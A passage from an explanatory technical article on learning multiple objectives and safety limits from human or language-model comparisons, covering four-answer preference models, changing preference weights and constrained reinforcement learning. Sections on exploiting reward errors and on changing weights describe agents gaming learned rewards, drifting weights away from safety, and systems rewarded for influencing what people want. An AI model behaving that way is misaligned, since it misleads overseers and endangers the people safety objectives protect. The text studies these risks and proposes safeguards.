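The last two results are possible even though the teacher's answers contained no information about the objectives that was missing from the true rewards. The baseline was the policy one algorithm learned from the true rewards in a limited time, not the best possible policy, and a different reward can be easier to learn from.

On the highway, the baseline improved at first, then got much worse and recovered slowly. Mu and colleagues suspect that the agent concentrated on speed and had to start exploring again once collisions began to hurt its performance. They think comparisons avoid this by teaching the agent which behaviour is better, such as safe rather than aggressive overtaking. For the energy task, they point to its randomness and complicated dynamics.

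Timing may be part of the explanation. The true penalty comes only at the moment of a crash, whereas the teacher judged clips of three or six steps. A clip that ends in a crash will often lose its comparison, and the reward model may then also lower the reward for the tailgating that came before it. An agent trained on this reward would be penalized before it crashes. The reward's scale may matter too. In their robot experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting the true scores.

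Spreading the true collision penalty over the steps before each crash would test the timing explanation, since the baseline could then perform as well. Until someone runs that test, the result is mainly evidence that this algorithm made poor use of the true reward in two simulated tasks, with five runs each, rather than evidence that comparisons contain better information about what people want.

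### Answering under given weights

People probably could not replace the scripted teacher. Drago and colleagues object that someone who answers under a numerical weighting must already be able to put numbers on the objectives. The reservoir example supports this objection. At a safety weight of 0.40, plan B leads plan A by 2 points, and at 0.45 plan A leads by 1.5. To get both answers right, a person would have to know the scores so precisely that they could write them down instead.

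Questions about one objective are much easier to answer. Most operators can say which of two weeks was safer, and LEMUR also collects separate answers for each objective. But the module then learns safety and supply on unrelated scales. These scales don't show how much supply is worth ten points of safety, so a weight of 0.6 has no clear meaning until someone looks at the resulting behaviour.

People could also answer according to their own unstated weights. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) aim to recover a hidden reward vector from such answers, but their proofs treat each behaviour's scores as known and estimate only the weights.

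For that easier problem, they show that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to $d/\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of objectives and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. Halving the error therefore requires four times as many comparisons. The result depends on strict assumptions that the person uses a weighted sum, makes errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and sees sufficiently varied behaviour. If all the clips did equally well on river ecology, for example, the person's answers would give no information about its weight.

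Computing the front is a bigger obstacle than collecting the answers. The method samples weightings of the objectives and finds the best policy for each. For $d$ objectives and an error of $\epsilon$, the number of weightings grows as $1/\epsilon^{d-1}$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 requires ten weightings for two objectives and 100,000 for six. The method also requires a complete model of how the environment responds to each action.

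The new method was tested on a small simulated thermostat that balances energy use against comfort. The true weights were 0.3 and 0.7, and the method's estimates averaged 0.23 and 0.77. Ordinary logistic regression, which produces one set of weights and one policy, had almost the same error (0.139, compared with 0.136 for the new method). The new method's advantage was that it also produced a range of policies.

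If the scores on each objective are unknown as well as the weights, comparisons from someone who always applies the same weights cannot reveal the scores, because the answers depend only on the weighted total. With equal weights, a total of 57.5 could come from scores of 95 and 20 or from 57.5 on both, and more comparisons from that person would not show which.

### A fourth answer

Drago and colleagues get more information by letting the person answer that two options are incomparable. Pb-MORL uses one label for both "equally good" and "hard to say", and other programs commonly discard a pair if the person can't decide. To support a separate label for conflict, Drago and colleagues cite an experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues in which people who could put off a choice were more consistent than people who had to choose. Someone may also hesitate because the question was unclear, but Drago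 and colleagues don't model that case.

The model extends Bradley-Terry to four answers. It starts from $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the difference between the two options' scores on each objective, and gives each answer a number:

$$h_{\text{first}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\text{second}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i$$

$$h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha, \qquad h_{\text{incomparable}} = \gamma\sqrt{d}\;\mathrm{std}(\boldsymbol{\delta}) + \beta$$

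The probability of each answer is its $e^h$ divided by the sum of $e^h$ over all four answers. The standard deviation, std, is large when one option is much better on one objective and much worse on another. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how readily the person answers "equal" and "incomparable". The constant $\gamma$ (not the discount factor here) describes how sensitive the person is to conflict.

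For plans A and C, take the scores in tens and set $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. A is 7.5 ahead on safety and 7.5 behind on supply. The differences cancel out, so "A is better" and "C is better" both get 0, while "equal" gets 1. The standard deviation is 7.5, so "incomparable" gets $0.5 \times \sqrt{2} \times 7.5 = 5.30$. The four exponentials are 1, 1, 2.7 and 201, which gives "incomparable" a chance of about 98 per cent. The same constants give these results for other pairs:

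| Pair | First is better | Second is better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 97.7% |
| A and B | 10% | 4% | 16% | 70% |
| B and D | 28% | 10% | 45% | 17% |
| B and a plan with 20 on both | 87% | 0.1% | 9% | 4% |

Plan B beats plan D (50 and 45) on both objectives, but only by 5 points, so "equal" is the likeliest answer.

If $\gamma$ is too high, the model classifies an uneven lead as a conflict. For example, an option that is 80 points ahead on safety and 10 ahead on supply is better on both, but at $\gamma = 1$ the model assigns a higher probability to "incomparable" than to "better". Some values of $\gamma$ avoid this error and still detect strong conflicts when there are two or three objectives, but no value does both when there are four or more.

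### Why training can get stuck

The program fits the model by minimising a *loss*, here the negative logarithm of the chance it gives to the person's actual answer. Training is easiest when the loss is *convex*, or bowl-shaped, because every way down then leads to the lowest point. Drago and colleagues first set out what any sensible model should do:

- If one option is far better on every objective, the likeliest answer is that it is better.
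- If the options have the same scores, the likeliest answer is "equal".
- If each option is far better on some objective, the likeliest answer is "incomparable".

They then prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets these requirements has a convex loss for every answer.

Plans A and C show that the loss is not convex. If the operator calls them incomparable, the loss is 0.02 when the model puts the difference between their scores at (7.5, −7.5). It is also 0.02 at (−7.5, 7.5), because the order of the plans doesn't affect this answer. Halfway between these points, the plans have identical scores and the chance of "incomparable" is only 17 per cent, so the loss is 1.74, whereas a convex loss could be at most 0.02 there.

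Training may therefore stop at a solution that is only the best among similar ones. Drago and colleagues bound the error of such a solution, but part of the bound grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink with more data. These answers reveal conflicts, but they also make the model harder to fit. Drago and colleagues give a procedure for finding the best solution overall when there are two objectives, but the problem remains open for three.

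### What the answers leave open

A model that predicts every answer correctly may still have the wrong objectives. With two objectives, the model may swap safety and supply, because the four answers don't identify which is which. An engineer can fix this by asking which of two plans was safer.

The answers also don't determine how far apart the two scores are. Suppose the operator's true $\gamma$ is 0.5 but the program assumes 1. The program can then learn scores of about 76 and 39 for plan A, instead of 95 and 20, and still predict the same answers. An operator who puts all the weight on safety would get the policy for a true safety weight of 0.75. This is harmless in the reservoir example, because plan A is best at every safety weight above 0.5, but on a front with more plans, the operator might never reach the safest one.

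With three objectives, the ambiguity becomes dangerous. Suppose a plan scores 90 for safety, 30 for supply and 30 for river ecology. Its average is 50, and reflecting each score around that average gives 10, 70 and 70. A model that reflects every plan's scores this way predicts the same answers as the true scores, because each plan's total and standard deviation stay the same. If an operator then puts all the weight on the first learned objective, believing it measures safety, the agent will seek higher supply and ecology scores and lower safety scores.

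The answers determine only the sum of the objectives. A policy that maximises the sum of the learned objectives also maximises the sum of the true ones, and policies for nearly equal weights stay on the true Pareto front. For more extreme weights and three objectives, Drago and colleagues can only guarantee that no other policy is better on all three by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective. If that range is 100 points, another policy could be better by 25 points on every objective. With four or more objectives, they have no guarantee for such weights.

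It would make sense to combine the two kinds of question by letting people give the four answers freely and also asking them some questions that each concern a single objective. This would tie each learned score to a named objective. Either way, an engineer should check the learned safety score against people's answers about safety alone before anyone sets a weight on it.

### Comparisons from a language model

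A language model can answer thousands of questions, which would be too many for a person. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to compare stretches of simulated traffic at a single four-way junction. Their program describes each stretch in words, including the queues, the number of vehicles that got through and the carbon emitted. The prompt includes the objectives and an overall goal, such as cutting emissions with little or no loss of throughput. They instruct the model to assess each stretch, compare the two, and choose the first, the second or "not sure or no difference".

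A run used about 20,000 labels, which Zhao and colleagues estimate took one to two million tokens and cost 10 to 20 US cents. That is only 50 to 100 tokens per comparison, which seems too few for two descriptions of a junction, but even ten times the cost would be far less than paying people to do the labelling.

The resulting controller did better than controllers trained on throughput or emissions alone. Its throughput was competitive with that of a controller trained on a weighted sum, but it emitted slightly more carbon, about 65 grams per second against 60. The team had chosen the sum's weights by trying nine settings, and using the language model avoided that search.

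In a second test, traffic was equally heavy in all directions and only the language model's instructions changed. When the model was told to balance the two directions, their throughput was almost equal. North-south traffic's share of throughput rose to 58 per cent when the model was told to prioritise it because of buses, and to 77 per cent when the model was told to aim for high north-south throughput because of possible emergency vehicles.

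The instructions clearly had an effect, but they didn't specify 58 or 77 per cent. An authority that wanted 65 per cent would have to try different wordings and train a new controller for each, because this method learns a single reward with the trade-off built in. The test doesn't show that a language model can recognise an objective nobody has measured, since the descriptions in the emissions task already contained both measurements. Zhao and colleagues also didn't compare the labels with traffic engineers' judgements.

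On average, 44 per cent of the labels were "not sure or no difference", and the program discarded them. If Drago and colleagues are right, some of the discarded pairs showed where throughput and emissions conflict. A separate label for "incomparable" could easily be added to the prompt, although a language model may answer "not sure" for different reasons than a person would.

### Exploiting errors in a learned reward

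Any reward model is wrong in places, and an agent that maximises its score will tend to find the places where the score is too high. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 50 points, and the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 5. The highest predicted score will be about 63. With 10,000 plans it will be about 69, so a more thorough search makes the agent overestimate its chosen plan by more.

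Christiano and colleagues found a related problem when they did not update the reward model during training. As the agent learned, its behaviour changed and took it into situations the reward model had not covered. The model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part could lead to what they call "bizarre behavior". They concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains.

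With several learned objectives, one bad model can ruin the result even if the weights and the other models are accurate. For example, a plan might truly score 10 on both safety and supply. The safety model predicts 10, but the supply model, which was not trained on any similar plan, predicts 120. In a weighted sum, this plan beats A, B and C at every safety weight below 0.54. Everyone who favours supply, and even some people who slightly favour safety, would get a plan that is terrible on both.

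Envelope Q-learning could spread the error, because it reuses futures it found under other weights. Max-min would reject this plan because of its safety score of 10. But if another plan's true scores were 10 for safety and 60 for the other objective, and the safety model rated it 90, max-min would prefer it to plan B.

Pb-MORL and the traffic controller both keep collecting comparisons during training and use the updated reward model to rescore stored experience. Zhao and colleagues also train three reward models at once. In each round, the program draws 5,120 random pairs and sends the language model the 1,024 on which the reward models disagree most. This focuses the questions where the scores are least certain, but it misses errors that all three reward models share.

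Separate objectives make errors easier to trace. An engineer can test the safety and supply models separately, each on new questions about that objective alone, whereas a single combined score doesn't show which part is wrong. Where a reliable measurement exists, the system should use it. A gauge already measures how much water is in the lake, so the operator's limited time is better spent comparing releases that might endanger people on the riverbank.

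## Following preferences that change during operation

A preference module that runs for months will eventually get an answer that contradicts an earlier one. Suppose the reservoir operator starts with a safety weight of 0.55 and in May picks plan A (95 for safety, 20 for supply) over plan C (20 for safety, 95 for supply). In August, the operator picks C over A. This reversal has at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different response.

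- The operator's priorities changed. At a safety weight of 0.3, C leads by 30 points, so the module should lower its estimate of the weight.
- The situation changed. A drought may have cut A's supply score to zero, while C, which keeps the lake full, can still deliver 95. At the old weight of 0.55, A now scores 52.25 and C 53.75. The module should update the scores and leave the weight alone.
- The answer was noisy. A led by only 7.5 points in May, and with $s = 30$ the Bradley-Terry model gives the operator a 44 per cent chance of picking C anyway. The module should change very little.

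A module that mistakes the drought for new priorities will carry the lower safety weight into the next wet winter.

### Telling the explanations apart

If the module records what each plan could deliver on the day of each answer, it can check whether one fixed weight explains all the answers. A weight of 0.55 explains both of the operator's choices once the drought figures are entered. *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media* (2016) develops a test of this kind for detecting when a person's utility function changed, and also covers noisy data.

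Repeating old questions can expose careless answers. It also helps track changing preferences if the options' scores stay the same. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a study where people chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually a few days apart. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of the pairs came back twice in every session. The descriptions stayed the same, so a different answer could not come from a change in the options. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

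Two different answers to the same question within one session are probably noise. An operator who gives the unusual answer one time in ten has a one in a thousand chance of giving it three times in a row, if the errors are independent. Three reversed answers on different days are therefore good evidence of a lasting change.

Even so, the module may be wrong to follow that change. Some participants relied increasingly on a single feature of the patients over the sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely show which explanation is right, and that people should also give their reasons. Their participants were laypeople judging invented cases over about two weeks, so the percentages may not apply to a professional who runs a dam for years.

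The usual remedy for real change, giving recent answers more influence, conflicts with the usual remedy for noise, which is to use a method that tolerates errors. If the module multiplies an answer's influence by 0.9 each time a newer one arrives, all the answers together never count for more than ten new ones. Old priorities then fade quickly, but a few careless answers can have a large effect. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) found that a training method built for drifting preferences beat the standard one in a synthetic test designed to include real drift.

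A module can also miss a change in preferences because of what it shows people. In *PREFER* (2026), a system that writes personalised summaries of reviews had to track a simulated user whose interest shifted gradually between topics. Its estimates lagged behind, and the version that picked material with some randomness recovered better than the one without. Active learning, which uses earlier answers to choose the next question, carries a similar risk. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which preferences involved many features and changed drastically. Actively chosen questions then did no better than random ones, and sometimes worse, because the choice relied on outdated answers.

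### Dynamic Preference Inference

A preference-conditioned policy can switch quickly to new preference weights once someone supplies them. When de las Heras Molins and colleagues changed the weights mid-game, the agent adjusted to them after a small delay. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) reports smooth transitions in a humanoid robot when the preference weights changed twice per trial.

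Finding the new weights is harder. Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters Now*, propose Dynamic Preference Inference, which estimates the weights at every step without asking anyone:

1. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one input to the next, reads the last three states. It outputs a mean and a spread for one number per objective.
2. The program draws eight samples from this distribution and converts each into weights that sum to one.
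3. A second network predicts the vector of returns for each weighting. The program keeps the weighting with the highest weighted total, which is the envelope operator applied while the agent acts.
4. The preference-conditioned policy acts on that weighting.

Training the first network means maximising

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{G}\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\mathbf{z}\mid e)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0},\mathbf{I})\big), \qquad \mathbf{w} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{z})$$

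Here $e$ is the recent history, $q$ is the network's distribution over the unscaled numbers $\mathbf{z}$, and $\mathbf{G}$ is the vector of the agent's estimated returns. The first term favours weights that give those returns a high weighted sum, and $\beta$ controls the strength of this effect. The KL term measures how far $q$ is from a standard normal distribution centred on equal weights, so it keeps the weights nearly equal unless the first term outweighs it. The formula follows from assuming that a history's probability rises exponentially with the score the weights give it.

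Two further losses steady the result:

$$L_{\text{align}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{G}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{G}\rVert}, \qquad L_{\text{stable}} = \lVert\mathbf{w} - \hat{\mathbf{w}}\rVert^2$$

The alignment loss turns the predicted weights towards the direction of the estimated returns. The stability loss keeps the prediction close to $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$, the weighting selected from the eight samples, so the network learns to predict that weighting directly.

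Suppose the agent expects to score 2 points higher on safety than on supply. With $\beta = 1$, the first formula makes a safety weight of about 0.70 the most likely. If supply leads by 2 points, the most likely safety weight is 0.30. Cao and colleagues list a multiplier of 0.1 for the KL term in their experiments, which would change these weights to 0.93 and 0.07. None of these weights depends on the person's priorities.

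### Results in the queue, the maze and the running robot

In the queue task, an agent waits for food or cuts in line and receives separate scores for progress, waiting time, fairness, energy and meeting a deadline. New arrivals, slow service or a loss of energy can disrupt its plans. In the maze, the deadline may suddenly shorten, new hazards may appear or each step may use twice the energy. Cao and colleagues trained each agent ten times and tested it on 200 episodes per run.

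| Method | Queue: return | Queue: success | Maze: return | Maze: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −24.2 | 17% | −223.6 | 0% |
| Fixed weights | −4.2 | 10% | 16.2 | 1% |
| Hand-written schedule of weights | −1.6 | 10% | −3.7 | 0% |
| Envelope Q-learning, weights set by event | −3.5 | 25% | 10.4 | 0% |
| Dynamic Preference Inference | 10.3 | 40% | 30.2 | 59% |
| Trained only on return | 15.0 | 1% | 85.6 | 0% |
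| Trained only on success | −5.6 | 47% | −15.3 | 61% |
| Detailed rules with event signals | 14.4 | 49% | 40.3 | 63% |

Dynamic Preference Inference clearly beat the first four methods and recovered faster in the first eight steps after an event in the queue. But three of those methods are weak, since random actions got the food more often than fixed weights did. An agent trained only on success succeeded more often in both tasks, but its return was poor. The detailed rules, which adjusted the weights at every step and could see the events, did better on both measures. In a third task, a simulated running robot, Dynamic Preference Inference succeeded in 81 per cent of episodes, against 53 per cent for an envelope method and almost 100 per cent for the detailed rules.

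The events in these tasks changed what the agent could achieve, but no person's priorities changed, and the designers measured success with their own scores. The results are decent evidence that changing the weights helps an agent cope with new conditions, but not that the weights match what anyone wants. Cao and colleagues report that the weights pointed in the same direction as the rewards, especially after events. However, training pushes the weights towards the estimated returns, so one would expect this agreement whatever people preferred.

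### When safety becomes hard to achieve

The alignment loss is smallest when the weights are proportional to the agent's estimated returns, so it discourages weight on objectives that are currently out of reach. If a storm is filling the lake and the estimated return on safety drops from 50 to 10 while supply stays at 50, the ideal safety weight falls from 0.5 to 0.17. If the agent counts floods as penalties and the safety return turns negative, the ideal safety weight is zero.

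Suppose that opening the gates would score 30 for safety and 20 for supply, while holding the water would score 10 and 50. An authority with a safety weight of 0.7 would want the gates open, by 27 points to 22. At a weight of 0.17, holding the water scores higher, by 43 to 22, so the agent would keep the gates closed when the people below the dam most needed protection from flooding.

Cao and colleagues drew on psychological research into how people let go of goals they can no longer reach. Letting go is often sensible, but an agent that maximizes a weighted sum already ignores an objective when every action scores the same on it. If every action scores 10 for safety, the safety term adds the same amount to every total, so the agent chooses by supply without any change to the weights. Lowering the safety weight makes a difference only when some action could still improve safety.

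In one maze episode, the agent avoided hazards more after new ones appeared, which seems to count against this worry. It did so possibly because a detour was available, so it could still keep its hazard penalty low. But in the storm, even the best action leaves safety low.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) finds that existing training methods may reward systems for influencing what people want. An agent gets a similar benefit without influencing anyone if it shifts its estimate of the preference weights towards easy objectives, which makes its results look better.

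Weights can also rise when an objective gets harder. Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot to carry loose boxes, with one weight for moving and one for keeping the load steady. A second network adjusts the weights using the robot's own motion sensors. During one test, the weight on the load was about 0.5 to 0.7 on flat ground, 0.8 on the way up a steep slope and 0.9 on the way down. The goal stayed the same as the weights changed, because the second network learned from a fixed reward for following the commanded speed and keeping the boxes in place. A run ended if a box fell.

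For the reservoir, the best correction would come from the operator. An operator who opens the gates by hand when the agent would hold the water gives up 30 points of supply for 20 of safety, which makes sense in a weighted sum only if the safety weight is above 0.6. Roboticists already learn from such interventions. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes methods that treat a push on a robot as evidence about the person's weights and immediately update the estimate of those weights. According to *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), several corrections considered together may reveal more than each does separately. A common update rule treats the weights as fully known after each correction, a problem raised in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018), so the module should keep a range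 of plausible weights.

Dynamic Preference Inference could use this evidence if the first term of its objective became the log-probability of the operator's recent overrides and answers. The alignment loss would have to be removed, or at least exclude safety. Either change may reduce success, since halving the loss's strength cut success in the queue from 40 to 30 per cent. The module would also need to determine why the operator stepped in, because the agent may have misjudged the storm even though the operator's preferences hadn't changed.

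### Drivers' votes at a junction

*Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) takes the weights directly from simulated drivers at a traffic light where two one-way roads cross. Every five seconds, the controller polls the approaching drivers, who want either fewer stops or shorter waits for everyone. Proportional voting weights each objective by its share of the votes, while majority voting gives all the weight to the objective with the most votes.

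The controller has a separate Q-network for each objective. It rescales each network's values for "keep the light" and "switch" so that they add up to one, then combines them using the voted weights. Suppose six of ten drivers want fewer stops and four want shorter waits. The network for stops gives 0.55 to keeping the light and 0.45 to switching, while the network for waiting times gives 0.2 to keeping and 0.8 to switching. Proportional voting gives switching 0.59 and keeping 0.41, so the light changes, whereas majority voting would keep it as it is. Units still affect the result after rescaling, because a network with larger raw values will produce a larger gap between the two options.

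Korecki and colleagues ran six traffic patterns 100 times each, with half the drivers preferring fewer stops and half preferring shorter waits. A controller trained only to reduce stops never switched the light, so traffic on one road waited forever. A controller trained only on waiting times caused many stops. The voting controllers fell in between, and proportional voting did better than majority voting in four of the six patterns. Korecki and colleagues also compared proportional voting with controllers trained on a single combined reward. In light traffic, a controller whose reward multiplied the two objectives did better than proportional voting on both. In heavy traffic, proportional voting roughly matched the better of two combined rewards on each measure.

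Korecki and colleagues kept each driver's preference fixed, so only the mix of drivers at the light changed. They begin with the idea that drivers stuck at a red light might stop caring about emissions and start caring about their wait, but they leave such changes to future work. The study therefore shows that a controller can respond to new weights every five seconds, but it doesn't test whether a module can detect that a person's priorities have changed.

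### Safeguards on changing weights

Slow updates limit how far the weights can move before someone notices. If the safety weight can fall by at most 0.01 a day, it takes 53 days to drop from 0.7 to 0.17, and by then the storm has passed. The same rule would make the operator wait weeks for a change they really wanted.

Namura and colleagues hold the weights fixed for 0.08 seconds at a time and penalize each change in proportion to its square. The penalty is weaker when the robot's commands or posture change fast, so the weights can change faster too. On a real robot, this system succeeded in 85 per cent of 80 trials, against 67.5 per cent for a robot trained on one combined reward. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of slow updates. In simulation, the best fixed weights for each terrain and load, picked with hindsight, succeeded slightly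 more often than the adjusted ones (74 against 70 per cent). A squared penalty is also weak protection against steady drift, because ten steps of 0.05 incur only a tenth of the penalty for one jump of 0.5.

Requiring the operator to confirm new weights addresses drift directly. The module proposes the weights, shows which decisions would change, and waits for approval. This can't work for a robot that adjusts its weights several times a second, but a reservoir operator usually has hours. The operator needs to see consequences such as "the lake will stay two metres higher in October", because "safety weight from 0.7 to 0.6" is easy to approve without thinking about its effects. Neither Namura and colleagues, Korecki and colleagues, nor Cao and colleagues tested such a step.

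The simplest protection is to fix the weight on safety and let the module divide the rest. With safety at 0.5, for example, supply and river ecology would share the other 0.5. The agent could then no longer lower the weight on flood safety during the storm. With only two objectives, though, the module would have nothing left to adjust. A minimum safety weight is more flexible because the weight can still rise. None of the three studies tested a fixed or minimum safety weight while letting the other weights change. Even with a fixed weight, the agent could still trade some safety for large enough gains in the other objectives.

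A sensible arrangement for the dam would let the module raise the safety weight on its own but require the operator's approval to lower it. Mistakes would then mostly waste water. Wasting water is also serious in a long drought, so the operator should get a warning when the safety weight stays high for weeks.

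## Limits that must not be traded away

Even if nobody can lower the weight on safety, an agent can still trade safety for other goals. Suppose the reservoir agent earns one point for every day the farms get all the water they need and loses ten for every day the valley floods. It will accept a day of flooding whenever that secures more than ten extra days of full supply. Raising the penalty to 100 only raises that threshold to 100 days.

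A penalty works as a ban if it outweighs everything else the agent could earn. Lin and Brown (2026) calculate in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* that if a run has $L$ steps and the other rewards at each step lie between $-r$ and $r$, a penalty above $2Lr$ ranks every run with an unsafe step below every run without one. For a year of daily decisions worth between $-1$ and $1$ point each, the penalty has to exceed 730.

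Such a penalty causes trouble when no action is completely safe. At 1,000 points per flood day, reducing the expected number of flood days by 0.001 is worth as much as a full day's water. The agent may therefore drain the lake to remove risks that the authority would readily accept. The penalty also doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so the engineer has to adjust it until the agent's behaviour looks right.

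A *constrained Markov decision process* states the acceptable level directly. Each step returns a reward and also a *cost*, which measures harm, and the designer sets a threshold $d$ on the expected total cost:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

For the reservoir, let the reward be the supply score and the cost be 100 minus the safety score. The costs are then 5 for plan A, 45 for B, 80 for C and 50 for D. A cost threshold of 50 is the same as the earlier safety floor of 50, which rules out C and makes B the best single plan.

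### The Lagrangian method

Most training algorithms maximise one number, so they need a way to handle the threshold. The Lagrangian method turns it into a price on cost, $\lambda$, that adjusts itself during training:

1. Start with $\lambda$ at zero or a small positive number.
2. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
3. Change the policy slightly to increase the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
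4. Compare the average cost $\bar{C}$ with the threshold. If it is too high, raise $\lambda$. If there is room to spare, lower $\lambda$, but never below zero:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{C} - d)\big)$$

5. Repeat until the policy and the price stop changing.

Suppose the step size $\eta$ is 0.02 and the agent immediately finds the best plan for each value of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ it picks C, which exceeds the threshold by 30, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.6. C is still best, so $\lambda$ rises again to 1.2. Now A is best, and it is 45 below the threshold, so $\lambda$ drops to 0.3 and the agent returns to C.

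The price never settles in this example. It ends up cycling through 0.6, 1.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5, and in each cycle the agent picks C three times and A twice. It never picks B, because the method maximises a weighted sum at any given price, and B's sum is never the highest. Over a cycle, the average cost is exactly 50 and the average supply is 65, which looks better than B's supply of 50, but three runs out of five have a cost of 80.

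A limit on average harm, like a safety floor on average scores, lets good runs offset bad ones, so it permits rare disasters. If the authority allows an average of one flooded house a year, a policy that floods none for 99 years and 90 in the hundredth passes with an average of 0.9. A designer can limit the share of runs that exceed a harm threshold, or the average harm in the worst few per cent of runs. Checking either limit takes many simulated runs, because very bad runs are rare.

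The agent also breaks the limit while it learns. In the example, it runs plan C twice before the penalty is high enough to stop it. This is another reason to train it in a simulator.

### Learning the cost from people's answers

Some limits are already defined, such as the dose bounds in brachytherapy, a form of radiotherapy. Others are hard to write down, such as the limit on releases that could endanger people on the riverbank. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns such a limit for language models from people's separate judgements of how helpful and how harmful answers are. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model and the harm judgements train a cost model, so an answer's helpfulness cannot mask its harm in a single score.

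Comparisons alone cannot locate a limit. Adding 10 to every learned cost leaves every comparison unchanged, but could move all the safe runs over the threshold. People therefore also label individual runs as safe or unsafe. The program treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary run exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is zero. If $\hat{C}$ is the learned cost of a run, the Bradley-Terry model gives

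$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\hat{C}}}$$

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that the Bradley-Terry model underestimates danger. Accidents often lead to further accidents, so a few runs have very high costs, but the model tends to learn a more symmetrical distribution. Suppose a robot is allowed an average of 20 collisions per run. In nine runs it has 10, and in the tenth it gets stuck among obstacles and has 200. The true average is 29, which exceeds the limit. A model that gives each of the nine runs a learned cost of −1 and the tenth a cost of 3 classifies all ten correctly, but the average learned cost is −0.6, which counts as safe. Training does little to raise the 3, because the model already assigns a 95 per cent probability to that run being unsafe.

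Their method, PbCRL, adds a *dead zone*. In the loss for unsafe runs, it replaces $\hat{C}$ with $\hat{C} - \delta$, so a run needs a higher learned cost to get the same predicted probability of being unsafe. With $\delta = 1$, the upward push on a learned cost of 3 grows from 0.05 to 0.12. PbCRL also rewards the model for spreading its costs out, because the agent learns little from nearly equal costs. The model trains on 18,000 labels collected beforehand and 2,000 from the agent's own behaviour. The agent then learns with the Lagrangian method.

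Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives the learned costs a heavier upper tail, but not that the tail is the right size. A run with 21 collisions gets the same "unsafe" label as a run with 200. In the example, raising the 3 to 4 would still leave the average at −0.5. $\delta$ therefore needs tuning. On a navigation task called Goal, where the cost limit is 20, the true cost was 27.46 at $\delta = 0.1$, 18.50 at 1 and 16.49 at 2. During the agent's training, the program adjusts $\delta$ so that the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labels, but this share doesn't depend on how bad those runs were.

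The table shows the average true cost on six simulated robot tasks, with a scripted teacher and five training runs per method. The first three tasks limit speed and the others limit collisions.

| Task | Limit | Agent trained on the true cost | PbCRL | Bradley-Terry | PbCRL's reward, compared with the true-cost agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 4.66 | 5.58 | 90% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.62 | 4.91 | 87% |
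| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 4.85 | 5.89 | 89% |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 18.50 | 26.97 | 99.6% |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 34.86 | 41.85 | 67% |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 37.51 | 50.78 | 97% |

PbCRL met every limit on average, while the Bradley-Terry version broke five of the six. On Button, though, PbCRL's cost had a standard deviation of 5.65 between training runs, so some of its robots probably exceeded the limit of 40. On Push, it lost a third of the reward.

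In two simulated highway tasks with a cost limit of 0.1, PbCRL had costs of 0.07 and 0.08. Li and colleagues report that it performed about as well as the true-cost agent, while the Bradley-Terry version exceeded the limit. The dead zone may not explain this difference, because on the blocked-road task they found that the two methods' learned cost distributions were almost equally far from the true one (5.9 and 6.0).

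The language-model test used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and people's judgements from the Safe RLHF dataset. A second language model compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model. It preferred PbCRL's answers 82.1 per cent of the time for harmlessness and 80.7 per cent for helpfulness, compared with 76.5 and 79.4 per cent for the Safe RLHF method. The test had no true-cost baseline, because nobody has a formula for harm. It was also fairly easy, since training on helpfulness alone raised the win rate for harmlessness to 60.7 per cent.

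### Limits implied by safe behaviour

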